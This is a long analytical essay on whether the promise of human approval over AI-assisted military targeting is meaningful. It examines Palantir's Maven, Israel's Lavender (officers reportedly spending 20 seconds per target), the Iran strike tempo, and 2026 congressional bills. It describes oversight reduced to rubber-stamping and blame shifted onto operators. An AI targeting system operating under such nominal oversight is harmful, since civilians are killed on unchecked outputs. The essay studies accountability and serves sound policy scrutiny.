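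Devitt borrows an account of institutional responsibility from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes accidents from civilian deaths that result systematically from an army's procedures, training and rules of engagement. Crawford thinks armies often mistake the systematic deaths for accidents. Devitt's example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after which individuals were punished but, in her view, nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems behind the attack. She also predicts that society will usually punish operators, but this has not yet been shown for AI-assisted strikes. She does not oppose the technology itself, and cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm that identified several ways AI could help, such as warning a crew that civilians have entered the area since the last estimate.

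The conditions that "cook" an approver include the number of targets a unit must produce, the score at which software flags someone, and the time allowed for each file. In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) collects statements about all three in Gaza. An anonymous Israeli intelligence source told +972 that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and had no time to study a target in depth. A Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 said that during the May 2021 war his unit ranked its results, "determine[d] thresholds", and updated its systems 150 times in ten days. The anonymous source may have exaggerated or described only one unit. The colonel was speaking openly and with some pride, and his remarks show that people far from the moment of approval adjust how the software picks targets.

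An invented example shows how much such an adjustment can matter. Suppose 1,000 people score above the threshold, 50 of them wrongly. A general who wants more targets lowers the threshold, which adds 500 people. The evidence against them is weaker, and 100 of them do not belong on the list. The list has grown by half, but errors have tripled to 150. If the same three majors have to clear the longer list in the same week, they have a third less time for each file.

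When one of those extra 100 people dies in a strike, the log contains a major's approval, and the army's spokesman can truthfully say that an officer reviewed and approved the target. The major might have caught the mistake, and perhaps should have. But the major would never have seen the file if the general had left the threshold alone. The spokesman has no reason to mention the threshold, so the blame can move from the general to the major without anyone lying.

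Defenders could answer that the general is human too. Wolf thinks the duty to take precautions begins long before anyone approves a strike, and would presumably hold the general to it. This is legally right, but then the useful thing for an official to say would be that humans set the threshold, who they were, and why they chose it.

### Palantir and its customers

Vendors have an interest in the same wording. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, defended the Maven Smart System in a 2026 BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He called Maven "instrumental" to the American management of the Iran war and described it as "a support tool" that helps people combine information. "There is always a human that makes the ultimate decision," he said. He qualified this by adding, "That's the current set-up," which leaves open that the set-up could change.

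The BBC asked Mosley about commanders under time pressure who might tell their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. He called that "a question for our military customers", who decide who makes which decision, and said, "That's not our role." He also denied that Palantir's software was rushing the Pentagon's decisions, and attributed the speed at which commanders now act to greater efficiency.

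There is a democratic argument for his position. Weeks earlier, in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had insisted that no company would dictate its operational decisions, and few people would want Palantir to choose which officers may approve a bombing. But a company can leave that choice to the army and still be responsible for its own work. Palantir's designers influence what an approver sees first, how many clicks it takes to reach the original intelligence, and whether the screen shows how old a label is. Filler, a defender of military authority, says developers are responsible for the limitations and biases they could have foreseen. Mosley spoke about how customers use the output, but his published answers do not cover what happens when a design fault makes that output wrong.

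The human's part can also be very small. Palantir representatives told Janes in May 2026 that parts of the software can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targeting information by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence work, said that a human remains in the loop but that the system is "adaptable" to what the military requires. Palantir therefore assures the public that there is always a human in the loop, but lets its customers decide how much that human does.

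Palantir advertises one feature that could help an investigator. In marketing quoted by Devitt, the company says another of its products, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, reduces legal and ethical risk by keeping a secure digital record of what operators and AI do. She objects that the material does not explain how an operator could verify what the AI presents. If the record contains only the approval, it mainly protects the company and the army, because it proves that a human clicked. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about robot swarms in crisis management, recommends logs that also record what an operator could see when approving a decision. An investigator could use such a log to tell whether the approver ignored a warning or never received one.

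The BBC also asked the Pentagon who would be held responsible if something went wrong with systems like Maven. The vendor had just said that this was a matter for the military. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

### When the blame reaches nobody

The Pentagon's silence fits a different criticism, which partly contradicts the one about crumple zones. "Humans will always make final decisions" doesn't specify which humans. It could refer to a very large group of people, and after a bad strike each of them can blame another. Even the unnamed Pentagon official who was most specific, in June, named only the operator and the whole chain of command.

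*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that AI splits responsibility among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, which becomes a means of evasion because none of them may take full responsibility for the killing. Downey similarly thinks that the human in the loop gives everybody an alibi. The software's apparent objectivity can make even the operators look blameless, he argues, because a wrong prediction seems to be a miscalculation rather than something anyone intended. Elish, by contrast, thinks the operator takes the blame for the system's failure, so critics who cite both Elish and Downey as evidence that the claim protects institutions are relying on different predictions about the operator.

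The number of people involved makes dispersal plausible. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, up from a reported 20,000 or more in May 2025. The estimate relies on Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. Few users handle any one strike, but some check labels that other AI programs have applied, and many people can handle a wrong label before it reaches a commander.

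Some contributors don't appear in the argument at all. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes the specialists who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, explain its limits to users and pass users' needs back to developers. When something fails, people tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error", and forget the integrators in between. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a targeting headquarters needs the same work. In the invented case of the bombed shelter, the developer may have built exactly what the army ordered, and the approver may have read everything on the screen. Whoever should have connected the software to the list of shelters would then be responsible for the failure.

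Responsibility also does not move to the developers just because an operator has less control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw an automated system with the help of decision support. In one condition, the support restricted how they could intervene. The researchers were especially interested in cases where the support was wrong. The restriction did not change how responsible the participants considered the AI or its developer. These were the overseers' opinions, not the public's, but they suggest that if an approver's responsibility shrinks, nobody else's automatically grows.

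Filler argues that responsibility can be shared without being diluted. In his scheme, developers answer for foreseeable flaws, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the legal and institutional framework. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* proposes a similar scheme, a matrix that links a system's actions to particular roles. This would work if an army filled in the matrix before a war and published at least the roles. An official could then say which post is responsible for the threshold and which for the approval. Most public versions of the claim refer only to "humans" or "commanders".

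### Telling a scapegoat from dispersed blame

Observers can tell dispersal from scapegoating only by following the cases of particular wrongful strikes to their conclusion. It is dispersal if the inquiry closes without holding any person or office responsible, because every contributor relied on somebody else's work. It is scapegoating if the army punishes an approver who had little control, while the people who set the quota, threshold and tempo never have to explain them. If a general or minister has to justify the threshold and faces consequences for it, the critics are wrong about that strike.

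An approver's punishment does not prove scapegoating, because some approvers are careless. Investigators could check by comparing the approver's error rate with those of colleagues. Suppose all three majors in the invented example approved wrong targets at about the same rate, and the rate jumped in the week the general lowered the threshold. Almost anyone in the job would then have made the same mistakes, so punishing one major for them would be scapegoating. If one major's rate was several times higher than the others' on similar files, that major probably deserves the blame. The comparison would require the approval logs, the dates of any threshold changes, and a count of approved targets that turned out to be wrong.

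Scapegoating is harder for outsiders to recognize. If an army quietly reprimands a major, the public sees nobody held responsible and may conclude that responsibility was dispersed. The outcome can also change over time. After Three Mile Island, the press blamed the operators within days, and fuller accounts of the managers and designers came later. A spokesman's statement in the week of a strike is therefore weak evidence for either outcome. The final findings are better evidence, especially if they list everyone the investigators questioned, because a list that included the major but not the general would be evidence of scapegoating.

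## The view that the claim is a promise others can enforce

On a third view, the claim's main value is that opponents can quote it back to officials, even if critics are right that officials make it mainly to calm the public. A government that has told everyone that humans decide cannot easily refuse to explain how they decide, and it looks dishonest if it then resists a law that requires humans to decide. Officials don't have to be sincere for this to work, but somebody has to be able to check what they do, as members of the US Congress tried to do in 2026.

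### When a public promise binds the speaker

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how such a promise can bind in *The Community Trap* (2001), an article about the European Union's expansion into central and eastern Europe. Several western governments expected to lose subsidies and influence if the Union expanded, and any of them could have vetoed it. But for decades they had described European integration as a project for all the continent's liberal democracies, and the candidate countries and their supporters inside the Union kept reminding them of this. The reluctant governments could not refuse openly without looking like hypocrites, so they gave way. Schimmelfennig calls this process rhetorical entrapment.

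Others can enforce such a promise only if the speaker has publicly endorsed a standard and cares about the opinion of an audience that shares it. The standard must also be clear enough for that audience to recognise a breach, because a speaker can reinterpret a vague standard.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, describes a related effect that he calls the civilising force of hypocrisy. People who argue in front of an audience have to justify what they want by appealing to principle, even if their motives are selfish. Nobody believes a speaker whose principles always match his interests, so he has to accept a principle that sometimes works against them. If he abandons it the first time it does, he looks like an opportunist. Elster compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly that began work in 1789, which met in public. He thought publicity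 also had a drawback, because people who have taken a position in front of a crowd find it harder to change their minds.

Human approval is easy for an army to maintain while it has plenty of reviewers and time. It gets harder when review slows strikes down or stops some of them, and only then can outsiders learn whether officials meant what they said. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine reportedly envisages moving to systems in which AI initiates actions. If that happens, opponents will quote Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will "always" make the final decisions. His other phrase, that humans are "in the loop", would be much less useful to them because it fits almost any arrangement.

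### A letter and a hearing

More than 120 House Democrats, led by Sara Jacobs of California, wrote to Hegseth on 12 March, the day after Cooper's video. They asked what role AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and at what point a human reviewed its work. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), they also asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school in Minab as a target, and "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

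The lawmakers chose the word "verify" well, because Cooper had promised that humans decide, and an officer can decide without checking anything. To verify a target, an officer has to compare it with some evidence, so the lawmakers could have followed a "yes" by asking who had checked and against what. But their question applied only if AI had identified the school. If Hegseth could say that it hadn't, he would not have to tell them whether anyone had verified the target. They would have done better to ask whether a human had verified the target, however it was identified.

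A secretary can also ignore a letter, and members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in April that Hegseth had not answered a letter she and other senators had sent him about his investments.

Questions asked in person were harder for him to ignore. On 30 April he appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee to defend a $1.5 trillion budget request. *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026), the committee's transcript, shows how much he told the senators about AI in just under three hours.

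Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI "make final targeting determinations", even with nuclear weapons. She then moved on to the war's unpopularity, so he did not have to respond. When she asked why he had made a 90% cut to the office meant to help the military avoid hitting civilians, he replied that no military works harder to protect them. She repeated the question, but her time was up.

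Republican Mike Rounds, the next questioner, invited Hegseth to finish his answer, and Hegseth brought up AI again without being asked. He called the suggestion that the military might use AI without a human in the loop "a classic Anthropic talking point". He added, "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made."

Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, tried to turn that sentence into a commitment. She asked Hegseth whether there would *always* be a human in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting. He talked about Anthropic, then told her five times, in varying words, that the department follows the law. He also said "humans make decisions" and "it is how we operate". Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, tried to help by saying, "So the answer is yes, Mr. Secretary." Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely." Rosen said she thought the issue was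 more important than following the law, and he finally told her, "AI is not making lethal decisions." She said that was what the senators wanted to hear.

Rosen got a flat denial from a cabinet secretary, and it is worth more than a video because he gave it on the record, before a committee that can call him back and read it to him. But the secretary spoke in the present tense and never said "always". He may have had a decent reason, since an unqualified yes might have been false for missile defences and other autonomous weapons.

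Hegseth's assurance that "we follow the law" is much weaker than it sounds. Directive 3000.09, which Rosen read to him, does not require a person to approve each strike, and the law of war does not expressly require it either. Hegseth could probably say the same thing without lying even if the Pentagon stopped having people approve strikes.

The exchange is a fair test of Schimmelfennig's conditions, and the results are mixed. Hegseth had endorsed the standard in public, but "in the loop" is too vague for anyone to show that he had breached it. He also probably did not care what his questioners thought of him. He had opened the hearing by calling the words of congressional Democrats and some Republicans the country's biggest adversary, so he had little to lose if Democrats thought him a hypocrite. His answer to Wicker is harder to explain this way, because Wicker was a friendly chairman who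 gave him an easy chance to say yes, and Hegseth still preferred his own wording.

### What senators can learn in private

Before the public session, the committee held a classified one, which Hegseth described to Gillibrand as an "unsurprisingly very different discussion than we have here with the cameras on". Elster would also expect the two discussions to differ. Officials may well be franker in private, but voters cannot hold them to answers they have never heard.

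Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia described the difficulty while questioning General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Kaine had read the classified legal opinion behind the campaign, the criteria for choosing targets, and the files on roughly the first 46 strikes. He saw "a profound mismatch" between what was happening and the assumptions in the opinion. He could not say what the mismatch was because the documents are secret, and he urged his colleagues to read them.

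Nothing in the exchange suggests that AI picked the boats. But Kaine had read the file on each strike in a set and compared the strikes with the rule that was supposed to govern them, which is what a serious test of the claim of human approval would require. So the records exist for at least one campaign, and a senator can get access to them. He couldn't show the public his evidence, however, and the general said only that he trusted that commanders were following the legal opinion rigorously.

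Congress had no such material on Minab. When Richard Blumenthal asked at the end of the hearing whether there would be a report on the school, Hegseth said the investigation was still open and gave no date.

### What the House bill would require

If officials answer every question by saying they follow the law, their opponents can try to change the law. Jacobs tried this with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican. They announced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July, and the official House copy of the bill also lists Valerie Foushee as a sponsor.

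The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would make any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" subject to "human command responsibility". The Pentagon would have to set up procedures that do three things:

1. Identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force.
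2. Ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever someone decides to use such a system to kill on purpose.
3. For five years, ensure that a commander or operator verifies each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

The bill exempts missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. It would add to Directive 3000.09 without replacing it, and it seems to reach further. The directive covers only weapons, whereas a strike on a target that Maven proposed is, in ordinary English, a use of force involving an AI-enabled system. Pentagon lawyers could dispute this, because the bill defines "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous weapon system" but not "AI-enabled system", and the section's heading mentions only weapons.

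Nominal approval would satisfy the second requirement. The sponsors joined its terms with "or", so approval alone is enough, and they did not specify how much time, information or freedom the approver must have. An officer who cleared forty targets in a minute would still meet the requirement. The Pentagon might not even need approval, because "oversight" could mean a person who watches the system and can stop it. The requirement also applies to a decision to *use the system*, which a commander could arguably make once for a whole campaign.

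The sponsors describe their bill in stronger terms than the bill itself uses. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026) and *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) both promise "meaningful human oversight", but the word "meaningful" appears nowhere in the bill. Adding the word would not settle much, because people would argue about its meaning, but it would at least give an inspector grounds to object to the forty targets.

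A duty to verify is different because an investigator can later ask what the officer compared the target with. If the procedure worked, the claim of human approval would mean that somebody had examined the evidence, as most listeners already assume it does.

The bill's wording is loose, though. It requires only a check against something that AI did not *exclusively* generate, although Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* summarises this as "a non-AI source". A satellite image labelled by software would probably pass, since a camera took the picture. The restriction could also be read as applying only to "data", in which case any "secondary source" would do, including another AI program.

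The error at Minab reportedly began with an old database label, which people had presumably entered. If a program had nominated the building and an officer had looked it up in that database, the officer would have found a source that was not exclusively the work of AI, and it would have confirmed the mistake. The sponsors could fix much of this problem by requiring a recent source that the program did not use and that the officer records by name.

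The first requirement, to identify who is responsible, goes well beyond "humans will decide". An inquiry would know whom to question. Elish might reply that the requirement would also write the moral crumple zone into law, because the Pentagon would have to name the operator but not whoever set the threshold or the pace. "Supervising" could cover some of those people, but a general who demanded more targets months earlier was not obviously supervising any one strike.

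The bill would give Congress only modest means of enforcing its rules. The Pentagon would have to send the armed services committees one report within a year, describing its procedures and how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force. The sponsors seem to have included the requirement to report on delays to reassure people who worry about slowing the military down, but it would also produce something close to a count of refusals. The bill sets no penalty for breaking the rules and does not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

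Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a commentary on the bill, argues that the bill addresses the right question but that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". A sceptic could go further, citing Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight make people accept algorithms they would otherwise reject. A law that a click can satisfy might do the same for targeting software, since officials could say that they complied with the Act instead of saying "trust us".

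That danger is real, but it depends on whether the bill keeps its verification duty. Even a loosely worded duty would give inspectors something to look for. If negotiators dropped it and kept "oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", Congress would add very little to what officials already say.

### The defence bill

The House sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee. Its best chance of becoming law was as part of the defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy and which Congress passes every year. But the sponsors announced their bill after the committee had finished its version of the defence bill in early June, and only five days before the full House passed that version on 22 July.

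Barrett had tried that approach in June with a weaker text. His proposed amendment, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have prohibited AI in autonomous weapons from using offensive lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment". It covered only autonomous weapons and, unlike the July bill, let the secretary of defense waive the prohibition.

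The Senate committee's draft contains more that an investigator could use than the House version does. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", let people intervene, and give those in control enough data to monitor them. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider similar issues.

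The Senate draft would also require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had worked for such a provision. Another Democrat, Adam Schiff, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* adds that the bill would require detailed records of how the military made decisions and selected targets, and would protect whistleblowers. The whistleblower protection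 could matter as much as the records, since much of what the public knows about quotas and hurried approvals in Gaza came from anonymous officers.

Republicans on the Senate committee accepted a text that came largely from two senior Democrats. This is the best evidence from 2026 that the claim can bind the Pentagon. When the Pentagon keeps saying that humans are responsible, its allies in Congress have no obvious reason to vote against a sentence that says so.

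It isn't strong evidence, however. Bloomberg Law connects the proposals to fears that followed the Anthropic dispute, and the Arms Control Association connects them to unease about the Pentagon's changes to its AI policies. Senators might have written the same provisions even if Cooper had never made his video. They also took "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's own directive, so officials would give up little by accepting that part. Entrapment would be easier to see if the Pentagon, unable to explain a refusal, accepted a rule it disliked, such as keeping the target selection records.

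The whole defence bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, with Democrats voting overwhelmingly against it in protest at the war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that supporting anything in defence amounted to "de facto supporting this war". House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the defence bill because of Iran. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *FY2027 NDAA*).

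The party that had pressed hardest for limits on military AI also held up the bill that contained them. Its members had a reasonable argument, since the bill also authorised a trillion dollars for a department whose war they opposed. But enforcing a promise about human approval was only one of their aims, and they gave it up, at least for a while, for a bigger one. At the start of September, the latest entry in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was a motion of 27 July on whether to take up the Senate bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI guardrails, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

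### Records that would test the claim

Whatever Congress passes, somebody will need evidence to tell whether commanders keep the promise. Six kinds of record would do most of the work.

| Record | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log, including what was on the approver's screen | Who authorised the strike, and on what evidence | A log of clicks proves only that somebody clicked |
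| Time spent on each file | Whether the approver could have examined it | An open file is not necessarily one that anybody is reading |
| Refusals, the reasons for them, and the later careers of those who refused | Whether approvers were free to say no | Few refusals may mean good nominations or careless approvers |
| The approver's rank, and any change in the rank required | Who has to explain the strike, and whether the army lowered the bar | A general can be as hasty as a captain |
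| The second source for each target, with its date | Whether anyone checked the software's conclusion | Two sources may repeat the same old error |
| Published findings on wrongful strikes | Who had to answer, and what happened to them | An army may investigate itself too gently |

It takes more than one kind of record to judge whether officers examine the targets they approve. Suppose the officers in one headquarters spend eight minutes on a typical file in peacetime and refuse 6% of nominations. A month into a war, they spend ninety seconds and refuse 0.5%. The software may have improved, or the staff may have done more of the checking before the files arrived. If so, the share of strikes that hit the wrong target should have stayed level or fallen. If it rose, the officers were probably approving targets they had no time to examine.

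Armies can test whether approvers catch mistakes without waiting for a strike to kill civilians. In an exercise, they could plant twenty false targets among several hundred real ones and count how many the approvers caught. An officer who approved eighteen of the false targets would be a weak safeguard, no matter how long they kept each file open.

The rank of the approver deserves more attention than it gets, because armies can move approval authority between levels of command, as the IDF has. A dated list of those changes would fill a page or two. It would also show investigators which senior officers made the changes, which an ordinary approval log would not.

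The House bill would produce some of this material, namely the identity of the people responsible and, for five years, a second source for each target. The Senate draft would add the data and logic behind target selection. But the House bill does not require anyone to record how long a person looked at a file. That is the simplest check on nominal approval, and software could do it automatically.

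### Reasons for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of these records secret. A log of what the approver saw may reveal which phones an army can intercept or how sharp its satellite pictures are. If Iran knew how many expected civilian deaths meant that a strike needed a general's approval, it could place its launchers near that many people. Hostile governments might target officers named in a published file. Early disclosure can also compromise an investigation, because witnesses may adjust their accounts to match what they have read.

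Publishing figures can also change how people behave. Officers who knew a newspaper would compare their review times might leave files open while they did something else, and a unit under pressure to prove its independence might refuse a few sound targets every week. This is a reason to audit the figures and to avoid judging officers by any one of them.

At the April hearing, Hegseth would not discuss measures of the war's progress in public because they were classified. General Caine told Kaine that the order for the boat strikes, which defines valid targets, was "classified in its own right". These answers may be correct, but neither man explained what harm disclosure would do, so listeners could not tell whether the secrecy was necessary or just convenient.

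The case for secrecy is much stronger for some records than for others. Raw logs from a current war should go only to investigators and congressional staff with security clearance. Investigators can publish findings on a wrongful strike with the intelligence sources removed and the officers identified by position. Armies could also publish, after a year's delay, yearly figures for a whole command, such as the share of nominations refused or the typical review time.

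Kaine already had access to the files, so his problem needs a different solution. The committee and the Pentagon could agree in advance on a few facts that members may state publicly after reading a sample of the files. For example, a committee might report that its staff had examined 200 approved targets, and state for how many the approver had opened the original intelligence first.

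## What approval consists of in practice

Neither Israel nor the United States publishes how long its officers spend on each target or how often they reject one. Outsiders have to rely on Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, totals that American commanders announced, and death counts. This evidence is detailed for a few weeks in Gaza but sparse for almost everything else.

### Six officers on Lavender

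*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its partner site Local Call, gives the fullest inside account of approval. The journalists interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

Before October 2023, an officer who wanted to add a person to the target list had to show that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his home and learn when he was in it. Staff could do this by hand because the list had only a few dozen names. After the attack of 7 October, the sources said, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to identify them. Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants.

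At first, officers checked the software's suggestions. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had selected someone. For junior suspects, the only remaining check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

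A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he did dozens of these checks a day and spent about 20 seconds on each. Listening to a voice was enough to complete one. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from stamping the approval.

B. thought the most common mistake came from a Hamas member giving his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The check could not catch this, because a man who had been given the phone passed as easily as a real fighter. The sources said Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

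The 20 seconds cover only the intelligence officer's part. B. said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", and the IDF says that a commander makes the decision to strike. Mimran and Dahan could therefore be right that more careful vetting came later. But the sources also described the later steps. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, without weighing each case. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and then rose again. In this account, the later steps were about how many bystanders would die, and nobody rechecked whether the man was a fighter.

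### Working through the Lavender figures

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number changed all the time, depending on how high a rating the army required. On days when his unit ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings. The figure is therefore the list's largest size and gives little indication of how many of those people the air force bombed.

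At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so ten officers working 12-hour shifts would finish in less than two days. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 12,300 hours, which would occupy the same ten officers for more than 100 days, or a hundred officers for about ten. An army with enough trained analysts could therefore have reviewed every name properly, though this would have slowed the campaign when the army most wanted speed. One of the sources, who defended relying on Lavender, said that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it."

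B.'s workload also suggests that the army had stopped asking for more than a brief check. If "dozens" means 50 targets, he spent about 17 minutes a day checking them. Twenty minutes each would have taken nearly 17 hours, more than he could have worked in a day, while five minutes each would have taken just over four. He presumably had other duties, but the number of files doesn't by itself explain why he gave each one so little time.

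An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 would mean that up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That figure is rough, even if the testimony is accurate. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The army also measured accuracy at a particular time, and each reduction in the threshold would have added people with weaker evidence against them.

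It is also unclear what counted as an error. The magazine first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that the other 10% were not members of its military wing, which is a different test. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a policeman on its payroll was affiliated with it but was not, for that reason alone, a lawful target. If the checkers counted such policemen as correct results, the share of people whom the army had no right to attack was higher than 10%. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which makes this more likely.

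The army did not bomb everyone on the list, because it had to find a man at home first and the expected number of civilian deaths had to be within the limit. The sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions. Others said that the army dropped its checks only after about two weeks, and that some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, it extended the tracking to everyone Lavender had marked. A 20-second approval may therefore have preceded relatively few strikes if E. is right, or thousands if the others are.

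### What the IDF disputes and what it leaves alone

The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it assesses military advantage and civilian harm for each target, not by category, whereas the sources described a fixed allowance for a whole class of people. Only the files on individual strikes could settle who is right.

Most of the other denials do not quite address what the officers said. The IDF said that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, but the officers' complaint was that colleagues attacked people whom nobody had confirmed. It also rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", but the officers had made the smaller accusation that the army marked tens of thousands. Neither the reply nor the IDF web page, which the army updated two and a half years later, mentions the 20 seconds, the 10%, the 37,000,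 or whether anyone checked a sample and relaxed the rules afterwards.

Elliott observes that the two accounts are partly compatible. In both, a person reviews the software's output, and the dispute is over what that person does. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can have a strict written procedure and still let people skip it during a difficult period. The IDF says that relying on a Lavender listing alone would breach its protocols, which is a reason to investigate the officers' testimony rather than dismiss it.

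Six anonymous people cannot establish how a whole army behaved. Readers don't know which units they served in or whether the journalists talked to others who disagreed. B.'s figure of 20 seconds comes from his memory of his own habits, which may not have been typical. But his account is more credible because it incriminates him. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", so he wasn't simply hostile to the software.

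Other reporting gives some support to +972's account. The three officers who told the New York Times that a listing on Lavender was enough might have been among +972's sources, so they may not be independent. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that senior IDF figures debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. They would have had little reason to debate this if every analyst had been examining every recommendation from scratch.

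Israeli commanders' statements from before the war also show the pressure to shorten approval. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the man who later commanded Unit 8200 wrote of a "human bottleneck" in finding targets and in deciding to approve them, though he still wanted people to decide whether to attack. In the 2023 lecture where he explained how his unit set its threshold, Colonel Yoav said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions." Both men affirmed human approval while explaining how software could take over the work behind it.

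The testimony is good evidence that, early in the war in Gaza, analysts in at least some target rooms gave only nominal approval to strikes on junior suspects. It is weak evidence of how common this was, and it does not cover what Israeli analysts do now.

### Five hundred targets a day in Iran

No American officer has given a firsthand account of approving strikes, as B. did, so critics of the Iran campaign have mostly pointed to its speed. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or about 21 an hour. That is slower than the 36 an hour that the Israeli Air Force announced for its first 100 hours in Gaza. In mid-May Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the total had passed 13,000 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

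Whether five hundred targets a day left reviewers enough time to think depends on how many reviewers there were and how many of the files they had finished before the war. The Pentagon has published neither number. The table shows the average review time for each new target under invented assumptions, with every reviewer working 12 hours a day.

| Reviewers | All 500 daily targets are new | 350 of the 500 were reviewed before the war |
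|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 4 hours |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 16 hours |

At the same tempo, a staff of ten might only glance at each file, which would be worrying, while a staff of 200 with most of its targets prepared in advance could spend more than a full day's work on each. The United States had studied Iran's bases for decades, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for the opening days. It was probably less accurate by the second or third week, when the easy targets were gone and crews were chasing mobile launchers. Files reviewed in advance can also go out of date, as one apparently had at Minab.

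The number of targets also overstates the work of approval. American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, but the Pentagon said these were at seven facilities, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. Once an analyst has established that a compound is a missile depot, they don't have to do so again for each of its 12 buildings, although someone should still check that none of the buildings is a clinic.

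A commander who personally approved 500 targets a day would have less than three minutes for each, even without sleeping. Admiral Cooper presumably did not do that. His command must have divided the authority among several officers or approved targets in batches, and both would be normal. The statement that "humans will always make final decisions" therefore covers anything from a general studying one building to a colonel signing a list of 80 targets.

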